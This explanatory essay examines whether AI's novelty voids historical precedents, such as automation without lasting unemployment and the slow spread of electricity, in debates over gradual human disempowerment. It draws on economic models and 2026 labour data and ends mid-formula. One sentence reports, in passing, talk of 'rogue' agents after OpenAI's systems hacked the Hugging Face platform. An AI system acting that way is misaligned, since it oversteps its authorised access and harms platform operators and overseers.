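# The unprecedentedness reply: whether AI's novelty voids social-science precedents on structural risk

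## The claim that AI has no precedent, and the charge of special pleading

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of harm from how AI changes incentives and power across a society, even if no single system or person intends it. One form is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces people in them. Firms, ministries and armies adopt AI because it is cheaper or better than their staff, and the public gradually loses influence over these institutions without any machine seizing power.

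Economists, historians and political scientists often answer this warning with precedents, meaning past cases, or general findings drawn from them, used to predict what AI will do to society. Machines have replaced workers for more than two centuries, and most of those workers eventually found other jobs. Electricity took decades to change the factories that adopted it, and people who regard AI as a normal technology expect AI to spread about as slowly. Retired people do little paid work but still hold a great deal of political power. Some precedents are grimmer. Rulers of oil states can do without taxing their citizens' work, and settlers wanted the land of some indigenous peoples but not their labour.

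Many AI safety researchers give the same general answer to the reassuring cases. They argue that those findings held while human labour was indispensable, and would no longer hold if human-level AI made it dispensable. Human-level AI here means AI that can do nearly all economically useful work at least as well as people and at no greater cost. The unprecedentedness reply is that a precedent does not apply to AI because AI removes a condition that held in every past case. Critics suspect that this reply is too convenient, since a person could use it to dismiss any evidence.

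### The argument from dependence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) built the case behind this reply from six claims. They first observe that large societal systems, such as governments and economies, broadly produce what people want. They call such systems "aligned" with human preferences, but don't mean that the systems are just or satisfy everyone. This alignment is also not automatic.

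They next claim that people keep these systems aligned in two ways. People do so explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, and implicitly because the systems run on human labour and thought. They conclude that a system becomes harder to steer in either way as it relies less on people. A strike puts little pressure on a firm that can replace the strikers with software, and a consumer without a wage has few purchases to withhold.

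The remaining claims explain why the drift might be large and hard to reverse. Economies and states already reward some conduct that is bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Economies and states also affect each other. A company can use its wealth to influence regulation, then use that regulation to gain more wealth, so a government may be unable to fix the economy's problems. On this argument, if several of these societal systems drift at once, people would end up unable to control resources or influence outcomes, and possibly unable to secure their own subsistence.

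The argument depends mostly on the implicit route. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with the US economy, where consumer spending makes up around 70% of output and labour has received about 60% for over a century. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because they can do useful work. Similarly, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to ensure that its citizens are represented. The general claim, which can be called the dependence premise, is that institutions have served people largely because they needed people's work, taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues write that the importance of this dependence is hard to see "because we have never seen its absence". Even regimes that committed genocide relied on human beings, which left people with some influence and, according to the paper, brought about the collapse of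 systems that failed to meet basic needs.

To find out how much citizens' welfare depends on their rulers' need for them, a historian would compare societies where that need was strong with societies where it was weak. If it was strong everywhere, no such comparison is possible, and the data would not reveal its effect even if the effect were large. The reassuring historical record could then mislead in just the way the authors fear. But the same gap prevents history from confirming the premise that welfare depends on this need. The economist Growiec notes that human rights, democratic inclusion and welfare states all expanded while demand for skilled labour was rising, and fears for them in a fully automated world. That timing fits the premise, but it also fits rival explanations, since literacy, wealth and city life grew over much of the same period.

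Taken literally, "never" is too strong. Rulers have needed their subjects to very different degrees, and some groups have kept or lost influence when there was little need for their work. None of these cases reproduces a world with human-level AI, but they are the closest comparisons available, and much of the dispute is about how to interpret them.

### Assumptions that nobody writes down

Jan Kulveit, the first author of that paper, extended the point to economic modelling in February 2026. An economic model compresses a complicated world into a few numbers and equations. In Kulveit's view, the mathematics is usually right and the hard part is the compression, which relies on assumptions so basic that economists seldom state them. Kulveit concedes that these assumptions mostly worked for earlier technologies. Technologists kept predicting that society would change beyond recognition, and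 economists who assumed a stable structure did better.

Kulveit argues that several of the unstated assumptions in economic models could fail together with advanced AI. These include the assumptions that only humans consume, that people's preferences are fairly stable, that someone enforces property rights, and that the separate agents in a market can be counted. Comparative advantage shows how much such assumptions can matter. The principle holds that a less productive worker can still gain from trade, because the more productive party cannot do everything at once. An AI system that can start another copy of itself escapes most of that limit. The principle remains true, but it is then compatible with a market price for human labour thousands of times below the minimum wage.

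Kulveit also considers an analysis that rests on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, where a failure in any one could reverse the result. The chance that all ten hold is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes independence, which probably does not hold. Suppose instead that AI has an even chance of turning out to be a fairly ordinary technology, and that each assumption holds with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.3 if it does not. Each assumption still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold rises to about 17%, nearly thirty times the earlier figure. Dependence can also lower the figure, as Kulveit notes, when the truth of one assumption makes another less likely.

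The same calculation can be applied to arguments for concern about AI. If each of the six claims in *Gradual Disempowerment* has a 60% chance of being true, and the claims are independent, the chance that all six are true is less than 5%. Judging the paper by that figure would be unfair, because some of the claims describe aggravating factors that its conclusion doesn't need. It would be unfair to many economic models for the same reason. Kulveit's qualitative point is sound, though. An analyst who holds ten things fixed should say so and should not present the result as a forecast of the whole.

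Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, makes a related complaint about how economists are trained. Textbooks divide the inputs to production into labour and capital, and students come to think of capital as tools that sit idle until someone uses them. An AI that could found companies, learn new skills and operate robots would not be human, but in most respects it would behave more like labour. Byrnes thinks economists classify it as capital anyway and so stop asking what it would do.

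This goes too far as a description of the whole profession. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) models the case that Byrnes says economists cannot see, in which computers can perform all economically valuable work. In the model, the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, falls to zero in the long run. Restrepo reached this result with the ordinary tools of economics by dropping the assumption that production needs people.

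### The record of false alarms

The critics can point to many people who thought their own time was the exception. In 1927 the US labor secretary, James Davis, asked whether machinery would leave the country with chronic and rising unemployment. In 1962 President Kennedy called maintaining full employment under automation the major domestic challenge. Two years later the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution told President Johnson that a new era of production had begun. In 1983 the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief predicted that displacement would cause massive unemployment over the following 30 to 40 years, a period that has now ended. ITIF's *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future*, a 2018 commentary from a Washington think tank, lists these warnings without dates, so that they read like current news, and then reveals how old they are. US unemployment was just above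 4% when it was published.

Investors make the same case today. Fortune (2026) reported on an essay by David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who called the AI "job apocalypse" a fantasy resting on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Other writers share this scepticism but are less certain. The economist Timothy Taylor wrote on his blog, Conversable Economist, in 2019 that he was "congenitally suspicious" of arguments that this time is different, but allowed that the current wave might be. In *King Ludd is Still Dead*, a 2012 Project Syndicate column, Kenneth Rogoff accepted that economists had been right that displaced workers would find jobs, but asked how much longer they would be right. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) traces fears about thinking tools back to Plato's worry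 that writing would destroy memory, and argues that the repeated alarms do not prove that the latest one is false, "but the base rate is informative".

Davis, Leontief and the rest expected machines to make a large part of the workforce unnecessary, and machines did not. Their failed predictions are therefore good evidence against anyone who is confident that labour is about to become dispensable. They are much weaker evidence about what would follow if it did, because none of these people lived in a society that had stopped needing human labour. The dependence premise addresses that second question. The list of past alarms is also selective. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, agreed that many past warnings about technology were wrong but pointed out that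 the warnings about nuclear weapons were not.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree less about the technology than about how to read the history of technological change. They also find that the first group bears a heavy burden of proof. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted in the 1900s that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The burden they describe applies to forecasts, so someone who argues only that certain findings would fail if human-level AI arrived has less to prove, but must still explain why that condition deserves attention.

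Other critics object to how little social science the warnings contain. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many unsupported claims and little about institutions, politics or social agency. Most of that literature concerns sudden machine takeover, so the finding applies only indirectly to gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, addresses the gradual scenarios and criticizes them for including only the feedback that makes matters worse.

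### What special pleading is

Special pleading is the fault of exempting one's own case from a general rule without showing a relevant difference. A driver who says speed limits should not apply to people in a hurry is pleading specially. An ambulance driver carrying a patient can ask for an exception without special pleading, because the patient's medical need is a relevant difference.

Special pleading is a term from logic, and critics of AI risk tend to make the charge in other words. The closest version is *But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026), a short post on a forum for effective altruists that never uses the phrase. AgentMa takes three arguments that the danger is overstated, one of them being that rulers have controlled coerced populations for millennia, and shows how believers dismiss each by imagining a more powerful system. According to the post, believers place superintelligence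 outside any sample of past cases, assume that enough intelligence can remove any bottleneck, and describe the future system so loosely that it can differ in whatever way their argument requires. AgentMa calls the resulting premise "self-sealing" because no observation could count against it. A commenter, Vivek S, replied that electricity and television are poor guides to whether AI will automate all cognitive work, because AI has a much clearer mechanism for doing so.

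AgentMa's examples concern superintelligence, which has no agreed limits. The structural argument depends on something more modest, a system that does people's work as well and as cheaply as they do. One can check over time whether such systems exist, so the argument is less elastic. But another of AgentMa's points does apply to it. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so a confident account of why institutions have served people also deserves some doubt.

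A related complaint is called AI exceptionalism. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) applies the term to companies that treat AI as too novel for ordinary legal duties, and cites the talk of "rogue" agents after OpenAI's systems hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That dispute is about who should be held responsible for harm, and a company's duties can stay the same even if AI proves every economic forecast wrong.

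### When an exception is legitimate

Economists have their own well-known argument for setting precedents aside. In 1976 Robert Lucas warned that statistical relationships estimated under one policy may break down under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The standard illustration is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment follows the rule

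U = N − a(P − E),

where N is its normal level, P is actual inflation, E is the inflation people expect, and a is a positive number. As long as expectations stay put, the data show a dependable pattern in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. A government that trusts the pattern raises inflation by two points and keeps it there. Workers and firms notice, E rises by two points as well, and unemployment returns to N. The government has bought nothing but inflation.

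The old data were accurate and the rule remained true, but the regularity failed because it depended on E staying constant and the policy changed E. The Lucas critique therefore justifies an exception only if its proponents can identify the condition behind the regularity and show that the new case changes it. Relationships whose conditions survive the change remain usable.

Philosophers of science have reached similar conclusions by studying extrapolation, which means applying a finding from one setting to another. Nancy Cartwright argues that a cause produces its effect only with the help of supporting factors, which the new setting may lack. One of her favourite examples is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers how to feed their children and seemed to work. A similar programme in Bangladesh had disappointing results. In many Bangladeshi households,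 the men did the shopping and the mother-in-law decided who ate what, so the mothers could not act on what they were taught. Someone who had asked beforehand why the Indian programme worked could have raised this doubt about Bangladesh without special pleading.

Daniel Steel describes a problem with applying findings to new settings, which he calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that a finding will transfer, one has to know that the new setting resembles the old one in the ways that matter, but someone who already knew the new setting that well would hardly need the old finding. Steel proposes tracing the mechanism in the known case and then comparing the two settings only at the steps where they are likely to differ. For example, to judge whether a substance that causes cancer in rats will also cause it in people, toxicologists compare how the two species break the substance down, without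 comparing most of the rest of their biology.

Nobody can inspect an economy that runs on human-level AI, so the circularity is harder to escape here than in toxicology. Researchers can still break a past outcome into steps and look for the one that involved human labour.

### The narrow claim and the test

The unprecedentedness reply has a strong and a weak form. The strong form holds that no precedent applies because AI is too different from anything before it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) comes close to this when it dismisses a sceptic's argument from history as a "false future equivalence". AgentMa's objection applies directly to this form. The strong form also undermines the case for structural risk, because the dependence premise is itself a reading of history, and anyone who discards all precedents has to discard the alarming ones too.

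The narrow form holds that particular findings rest on particular assumptions, and that human-level AI would break some of them. It has to make its case finding by finding, and it can lose. This is the form worth examining, and the requirements that Lucas, Cartwright and Steel place on an honest exception turn into four questions for any precedent:

1. What mechanism, meaning what series of causal steps, produced the outcome?
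2. Did any of those steps need human labour, whether as work, as a source of taxes or as military service?
3. How completely would human-level AI remove that need?
4. Would the answer be the same if the precedent pointed the other way?

A social-science finding applies to AI if its mechanism would still operate once institutions no longer need human labour. If no step in the mechanism depends on that labour, the unprecedentedness reply fails, however novel AI may be in other respects. A precedent whose mechanism nobody can identify is only a correlation and deserves less weight in either side's argument.

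Whether AI would completely remove the need for people matters because that need could instead shrink, and at different rates for workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In Restrepo's model, AI takes over all the work that growth depends on, while some inessential work may remain for people. They would still have jobs, but a strike would no longer threaten the economy. In such a world, a precedent that depends on people having work might still apply even though one that depends on their bargaining power would not.

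The demand for equal treatment is the easiest to neglect, and the horse precedent is a good test of it. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts how tractors and motor vehicles improved until they could replace horses in practically every role, after which the US horse population fell to 70% below its peak by 1950 and 85% below by 1960. The essay concludes that no economic law rules out permanent mass unemployment. That conclusion applies to AI too, because horses were displaced by a cheaper general substitute, which human-level AI would be by definition. But horse numbers also collapsed because owners decided how many to breed, and horses had no property, no vote and no means of organising. People start with all of these, and the horse precedent doesn't show whether they could keep them if they were no longer needed.

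## Two centuries of automation without lasting mass unemployment

Machines have been taking over people's work since English manufacturers began installing spinning machines in the 1770s, but they have never caused permanent mass unemployment, though many writers expected them to. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) trace this fear from the 18th century onwards in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*. In 1772 Thomas Mortimer hoped never to see sawmills, because they would "exclude the labour of thousands of the human race". The economist David Ricardo at first believed machinery benefited everyone, but he added a chapter to the 1821 edition of the *Principles of Political Economy* warning that it could make workers redundant.

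Ricardo reasoned that employers paid wages out of a limited fund, so money spent on machines was no longer available for wages. But he thought this a rather special case and expected higher productivity to raise saving, and eventually demand for labour. Most economists had lost interest in the question by the late 19th century. Interest revived in the 1930s, when Ewan Clague, later the US Commissioner of Labor Statistics, predicted that machines would displace workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them.

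Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, discussed Ricardo's forecast in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Machines did take over the jobs that Ricardo worried about. But the share of Americans of prime working age with jobs is now higher than at any time except around 2000, which Imas thinks would have astonished Ricardo.

The other main piece of evidence is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, which stayed at roughly 60% over two centuries of automation. If machines had been replacing labour on balance, their owners' share should have grown. Economists call this stability a Kaldor fact, after Nicholas Kaldor, who listed the long-run regularities of economic growth. Imas finds it remarkable given how much work machines have taken over. Economists disagree about whether the labour share has fallen in recent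 decades, partly because statisticians have changed how they count income.

The record is much worse for the workers who were displaced. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* compares two waves of machinery in the English cotton industry. Spinning machines put home spinners out of work but made yarn cheap, and many spinners took up weaving, which was booming. About a generation later came the power loom, which could do the work of 10 to 20 hand weavers. It created few factory jobs, and this time the displaced workers had no other work to move into. Hand weavers' average pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to less than 100 by 1820. Even factory workers' real wages grew little between 1806 and 1835.

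Mokyr and colleagues describe this transition as largely confined to one generation, which for a weaver could mean the rest of a working life. According to Imas, American telephone operators displaced between 1920 and 1940 also found other work, but at lower pay. The precedent is therefore good evidence against permanent mass unemployment, but it gives little reason to expect that displaced workers will recover what they lose.

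### Why the work came back

According to Mokyr and colleagues, lasting mass unemployment did not follow because the machines of the early 19th century could replace only a limited number of human activities and raised demand for others. Factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Inventors also created entirely new products, and industries grew up to make them. A weaver's children could become engineers or telegraph operators, a possibility economists of the time largely missed.

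Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built this explanation into a model published in 2018. They treat production as a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, and this displacement lowers demand for labour. But automation also cuts costs, which leaves customers with more to spend on other things, including things that people still make. Firms also invent new tasks, which people take on because machines cannot yet do them as well. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement.

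Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks and spends the same amount on each. People do 60 of them and machines do 40, so labour receives 60% of income. Machines then take over ten more tasks, and the labour share drops to 50%. Next, ten new tasks appear that people do better, while ten old tasks done by machines become obsolete. People are back to 60 tasks and 60% of income. If this goes on for two centuries, machines can take over almost every task that existed at the start and the labour share will hardly have changed.

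In the model, new tasks need not appear as fast as automation eliminates old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that in the United States, new tasks raised demand for labour about as much as automation reduced it for four decades after the Second World War, but have not made up for the loss since the late 1980s. They also describe one stabilising force: automation makes labour cheaper, so inventors gain less by automating further and more by devising tasks for people.

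All of this depends on people being better, or at least cheaper, than machines at the new tasks. Suppose that machines in the example can do the ten new tasks as soon as someone thinks of them. People then stay at 50 tasks, and the next wave of automation takes them to 40. Customers still spend what they save, but increasingly on things that machines make. The stabilising force also fails, because inventors have no reason to devise tasks for people, however low their wages, if machines would do them for less. Human-level AI, by definition, puts the economy in this position.

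In *What would "peak human" look like?*, a reply to Mokyr and colleagues, Brad DeLong argues that each machine that replaced human muscle or fingers, from the potter's wheel to the mechanised factory, was useless without something to keep it on course. Human brains were by far the best control mechanism available, so more machines meant more work for brains. DeLong worries that machines are now starting to replace the brains as well.

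Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI who was interviewed alongside Imas, thinks that in one sense nobody has ever completely automated anything. A factory may run without workers, but people helped to build its machines, mine the metal and design the parts. Trammell adds up what labour and capital receive along a product's whole supply chain. For computers and electronics made in the United States, capital's share has held steady at around 50%, so about half of the money still goes to workers.

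This precedent therefore fails the test for carrying over to a world with human-level AI. Displaced workers could find new work only because human labour was still better than machines at something, which was true in every economy of the past two centuries. The standard explanation of why automation turned out well already includes this condition, so rejecting the precedent on these grounds isn't special pleading.

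However, the exception covers only human-level AI. As long as AI systems do some tasks well and others badly, people can still move into the remaining tasks, as they did in earlier waves of automation. Someone who expects such AI to cause permanent mass unemployment has to explain why new tasks for people would stop appearing or would appear too slowly. How fast firms adopt AI also matters, since people need time to move into new tasks.

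### What human work would earn

It does not follow that wages would collapse. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have studied what they call worker-replacing technology, meaning machines that do what a worker does and so, in effect, add to the supply of workers. In a simple version of such an economy,

output = √(K × L),

where K is the amount of other inputs, such as buildings and tools, and L is the number of workers, human and mechanical. With this formula, competition gives half of output to the workers and half to the owners of K.

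In an economy with 100 units of K and 100 people, output is 100 and the people earn 50. Adding 300 machine workers doubles output to 200. Half of that, 100, is payment for work, but people are now only a quarter of the workforce, so their total pay falls from 50 to 25.

The people's pay recovers if K is something investors can build more of, which they will do because each unit now earns more than before. Once K reaches 400, output is 400 and the people again earn 50, as much as at the start, although this is now one-eighth of all income. If K is land, which nobody can build, their pay stays at 25. Either way, the owners of land, buildings and machines gain more than the workers lose. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a government could in principle tax those gains and fully compensate the workers. The model does not address the political question of whether a government would choose to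 do so.

Restrepo, who helped to build the task model, has since worked out what happens when its central assumption fails. In that later model, doing any kind of work by computer uses computing power, the supply of which keeps growing. The model assumes less than human-level AI, because a computer's work may at first cost more than a person's wage. People may keep inessential work such as hospitality and live performance.

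A person's pay then depends on how much computing power an employer saves by hiring that person. If replacing someone's most demanding work would take C units of computing power, and one more unit would add A to output, the person can earn at most A × C. People earn exactly that much for work that computers also do, and less for work left to humans, because firms would switch to computers if those people cost more. In the long run neither A nor C grows, so wages stop rising even if the economy keeps getting richer.

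As a simplified illustration, suppose human work is worth a fixed 100 units a year. When machines also produce 100 units, people earn half of all income. When machine output reaches 9,900 units, people earn only 1%, though they can buy as much as before. If machine output doubles every year, this fall takes less than seven years.

The real decline could take longer to begin. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. On those numbers, eight billion brains have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of today's computers. If replacing a worker took as much computing power as the worker's brain has, human work would remain most of the total until computing had grown enormously. But engineers may find ways to do the same work with far less computing power, and human work's share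 would then fall much sooner. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the combined capacity of all human brains negligible.

Restrepo's most surprising result is that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. In principle, a small group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce goods exactly as people did before, and earn the old wages. In a competitive economy that already uses its workers efficiently, moving them into the zone cannot raise total output, so they must add at least as much to output outside it. Since competition pays workers what they add to output, their wages outside must be at least as high as the old wages.

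The main limit of this result, as Restrepo states, is that it assumes labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid a much richer AI economy to get them. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of such resources, and notes that even if it didn't, the combined income from wages and land would still rise. That would do little to help workers who rent, because the gains from more expensive land go to landlords.

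The result also concerns the sum of all wages, so some groups of workers can lose while the total rises. Restrepo compares two paths to the final state. If computing power limits automation, firms automate a little at a time and total wages rise smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and software is the limit, each breakthrough can automate a kind of work all at once. Workers whose last remaining task is automated this way see their pay drop suddenly, because they had been earning extra for a skill that no machine could match.

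For structural risk, the labour share may matter more than the level of wages, because the dependence premise concerns what institutions would lose if people stopped working. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, whereas in the world of the model "we would not be missed". A government or firm in that world could pay its people well and still have no economic reason to listen to them.

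### Comparative advantage and copies

Some economists answer that trade protects the weaker party. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on much better-paid legal work. They argue that AI systems will likewise be used for what they do best, leaving the rest to people.

Kulveit's point about copying undercuts the argument from comparative advantage, because giving an AI system one more task costs only as much as running one more copy. If a person takes a day to write a report that an AI system can write for ten cents, no client will pay the person more than ten cents for it. The person might still find a buyer at nine cents, but nobody can live on nine cents a day. Kulveit adds that very cheap work may find no buyer at all once employers count the trouble of managing it. Modern firms don't hire young children, for example,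 even though children also have a comparative advantage in something.

Restrepo also rejects the textbook reassurance based on comparative advantage, for a different reason. If AI did only some kinds of essential work and people did the rest, AI's part would keep expanding while the human part stayed the same size, and growth would stall unless AI began doing the human part too. Restrepo adds that Ricardo never showed that both trading partners must specialise. A much larger country can go on producing everything, and its costs then set the prices at which the smaller one trades, which is the position people would be in with human-level AI.

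Kulveit and Restrepo therefore agree that the cost of computing would cap what people can earn, and the open question is how high that cost would be. Buyers will bid up the price of computing power that can do any kind of work, because it has many possible uses, even if ten cents a report looks very cheap. Patel notes that the H100, a chip widely used for AI, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although better chips have come out since. In Restrepo's model, computing stays valuable enough to hold up total wages. Wages could fall to Kulveit's figure, thousands of times below the legal minimum, if computing became very cheap or if scarce land and energy invalidated Restrepo's argument. Neither thinks comparative advantage would preserve labour's share of income.

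### Work that people want from people

Imas's stronger reply is that for some work the human is part of the product. The essay posted as MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) opens with Starbucks, which sells a highly standardised product and has long had the technology to make it with fewer staff. The company tried more automation, concluded this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy whose goods and services customers value more because a person was involved.

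Imas and colleagues tested the idea by asking people how much of their own money they would pay for an art print. Some were told that a person had made it, others that AI had. When the print was the only one, people valued the human version much more highly. When they heard that there would be 500 copies, the price of the human version fell a lot and the price of the AI version did not change. Imas concludes that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist, which mass production weakens. The experiment shows that such a preference exists, but results for a single art print are weak evidence of how much people would spend on human-made work across a whole economy.

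Imas doesn't think the sector would consist mainly of ballerinas. A doctor fills out insurance forms, calls drug companies and talks to patients. AI might do everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient. If patients would pay extra for a person to do that part, the doctor would still have a job. Restrepo doubts that such preferences are fixed. An AI therapist that never tired, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour might make up for the missing human touch, and few parents would refuse a sick child better treatment just because a machine provided it.

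The size of this sector depends on what people do with their extra income. If they soon have all the machine-made goods they want, they will spend the rest on one another's services, and the labour share could hold steady or even rise. Computing offers some precedent. Computing power has increased by a factor of trillions, yet the share of the economy spent on it has been declining because each additional unit was worth less.

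Trammell expects the opposite. A Mongolian economist trying to predict the effects of automation some six hundred years ago, knowing only horses, yurts and yogurt, might have concluded that people would quickly have enough of each and spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact, inventors kept creating new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible part of total spending. Imas accepts that if new machine-made products arrive fast enough, labour's share goes to zero even though everyone can have all the human services they want. Patel adds that people would buy from both humans and machines, but firms run by machines would have no use for a human barista, so money would keep flowing out of the human part of the economy.

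Neither side can settle this with current data. Imas says that economists do not know how strongly people prefer human service in most jobs, or how that preference responds to price. Even a large relational sector would weaken the dependence premise only a little, because people's wages would come mostly from other people, and the machines that produced food, energy and weapons would run without human workers.

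It might also change how people treat one another. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier looks at societies where relationships counted for more than work, including the royal court at Versailles and the Italian American West End of Boston in the 1950s. She finds them exclusive and conformist. The West Enders had close ties with relatives and friends but distrusted anyone who tried to lead, and they repeatedly failed to organise against the demolition of their neighbourhood. They were also poor and faced hostile officials, so their case is only weak evidence that personal ties are a poor substitute for bargaining power.

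### The comparison with horses

Wassily Leontief, whose 1983 forecast of mass unemployment failed, compared workers to the horses that tractors had replaced. DeLong uses the same comparison to test economists' usual argument for optimism, which is that machines lower prices and consumers spend the savings on other things, creating new work. A century ago, someone could have argued in the same way that this spending would create new uses for horses, since they are strong, fast and intelligent. But demand for horses fell until the marginal horse was no longer worth its feed and care.

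The comparison with horses is useful because it separates having some economic value from being able to live on it. Horses never became completely useless, and comparative advantage applied to them as much as to anyone, but their work was worth less than the cost of keeping them. This mechanism doesn't depend on human labour being scarce, so it carries over to human-level AI. Restrepo's result leaves open whether people could live on their wages, since wages might hold steady while the cost of land, food and energy could still rise above them.

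Imas answers that customers cared only about what a horse could do, whereas they sometimes care about who serves them. This helps to the extent that the relational sector is large. People also have property and votes, which horses lacked, and someone with enough shares or land doesn't need a wage. Restrepo suggests that a government could give everyone an income that doesn't depend on work, either by redistributing the gains through a universal income or by treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the earnings.

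Relying on property and votes concedes most of the argument about wages. The history of automation is also no evidence that people could keep either without valuable labour, because workers' labour was valuable throughout. DeLong asked what would happen to people who own nothing if their work stopped being worth its cost. Property would not protect them, and a vote would help them only as long as governments responded to it.

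### American workers in late 2026

According to the latest figures, unemployment in the United States is low, but workers receive a shrinking share of what the economy produces. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). It had fallen slightly, but only because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Hourly wages rose by 3% in a year and prices by about 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than a year earlier.

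Labour's share of income is at a record low on two official measures. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) uses a different method and gives a labour share of 52.8% for the second quarter, the lowest since that series began in 1947. That measure stood at 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Both current shares are well below the old figure of 60%.

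Much of the decline in the labour share came before today's AI systems existed. Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, names automation, globalisation and weaker unions as causes. In the task model, the labour share falls whenever machines take over old tasks faster than people find new ones, which can happen with ordinary machines. The weak hiring may also have causes other than AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects it with high interest rates and inflation, while one economist Rainey quotes thinks firms have run out of people to hire.

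Productivity data are another reason for caution, because output per hour should be growing unusually fast if AI were already replacing workers on a large scale. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but quarterly figures are volatile. Over the whole year it grew by 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), which is the average annual rate since 1947.

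These numbers are good evidence that the American economy still needs human labour. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen if it stopped needing it, and they might give little warning of that change. Most adults need an income and will take worse-paid work if they have to, so a fall in demand for labour tends to reduce wages more than the number of jobs. Imas considers a gradual decline of this kind one of the worst cases politically, because governments respond to a sudden jump in unemployment but may ignore a slow shift into poorer jobs.

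Wages could also rise for a long time before they fell. In a simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, automation at first makes the remaining human work more valuable, because labor is scarce in an increasingly productive economy. Wages collapse only after machines take over about 80% of tasks. Until then, wage figures would look reassuring for decades, or for a few years if automation was fast.

Economists who want an earlier signal could track who gets the new tasks, which would show whether reinstatement is still working. Imas complains that economists barely collect such data, and that the main US database of jobs and their tasks is rarely updated and of poor quality. They could also track Trammell's measure of what people earn along a product's whole supply chain. Trammell expects some products to eventually need no human work at any stage, from the mine to the shop, which is not yet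 true of any product.

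## Electricity and the slow spread of new technologies

Workers who lose their jobs to machines have more time to find other work if employers adopt the machines slowly. The best-known evidence that adoption is slow comes from electricity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, compared computers with electric power, which had taken about four decades to make factories much more productive.

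Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that electric motors still made up less than 0.5% of the mechanical power capacity of American factories at the end of the 1880s. The electrified share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it passed 50% only in the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital combined, also surged in the 1920s.

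### Why factories gained so little at first

A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, and belts carried its power to every machine. Owners therefore stacked production on many floors around the engine, according to History News Network, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn the old shafts and belts, so their factories worked much as before.

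The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so engineers could arrange them in the order of the work. Firms also had to find, mostly by trial and error, new ways to supervise production and train workers.

The delay had other causes besides slow learning. The main components of a general electricity supply were in place only around 1902, and power was expensive. Its real price fell by 1.3% a year in the decade before then and by 6.8% a year in the decade after. A factory owner who kept the steam engine in 1895 may have calculated that switching to electricity was not worth the cost.

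Some of the delay was also arithmetic. Suppose a new method cuts costs by a fraction s wherever firms use it, and they use it for a share d of production. Average cost, as a fraction of its old level, is then

1 − s × d.

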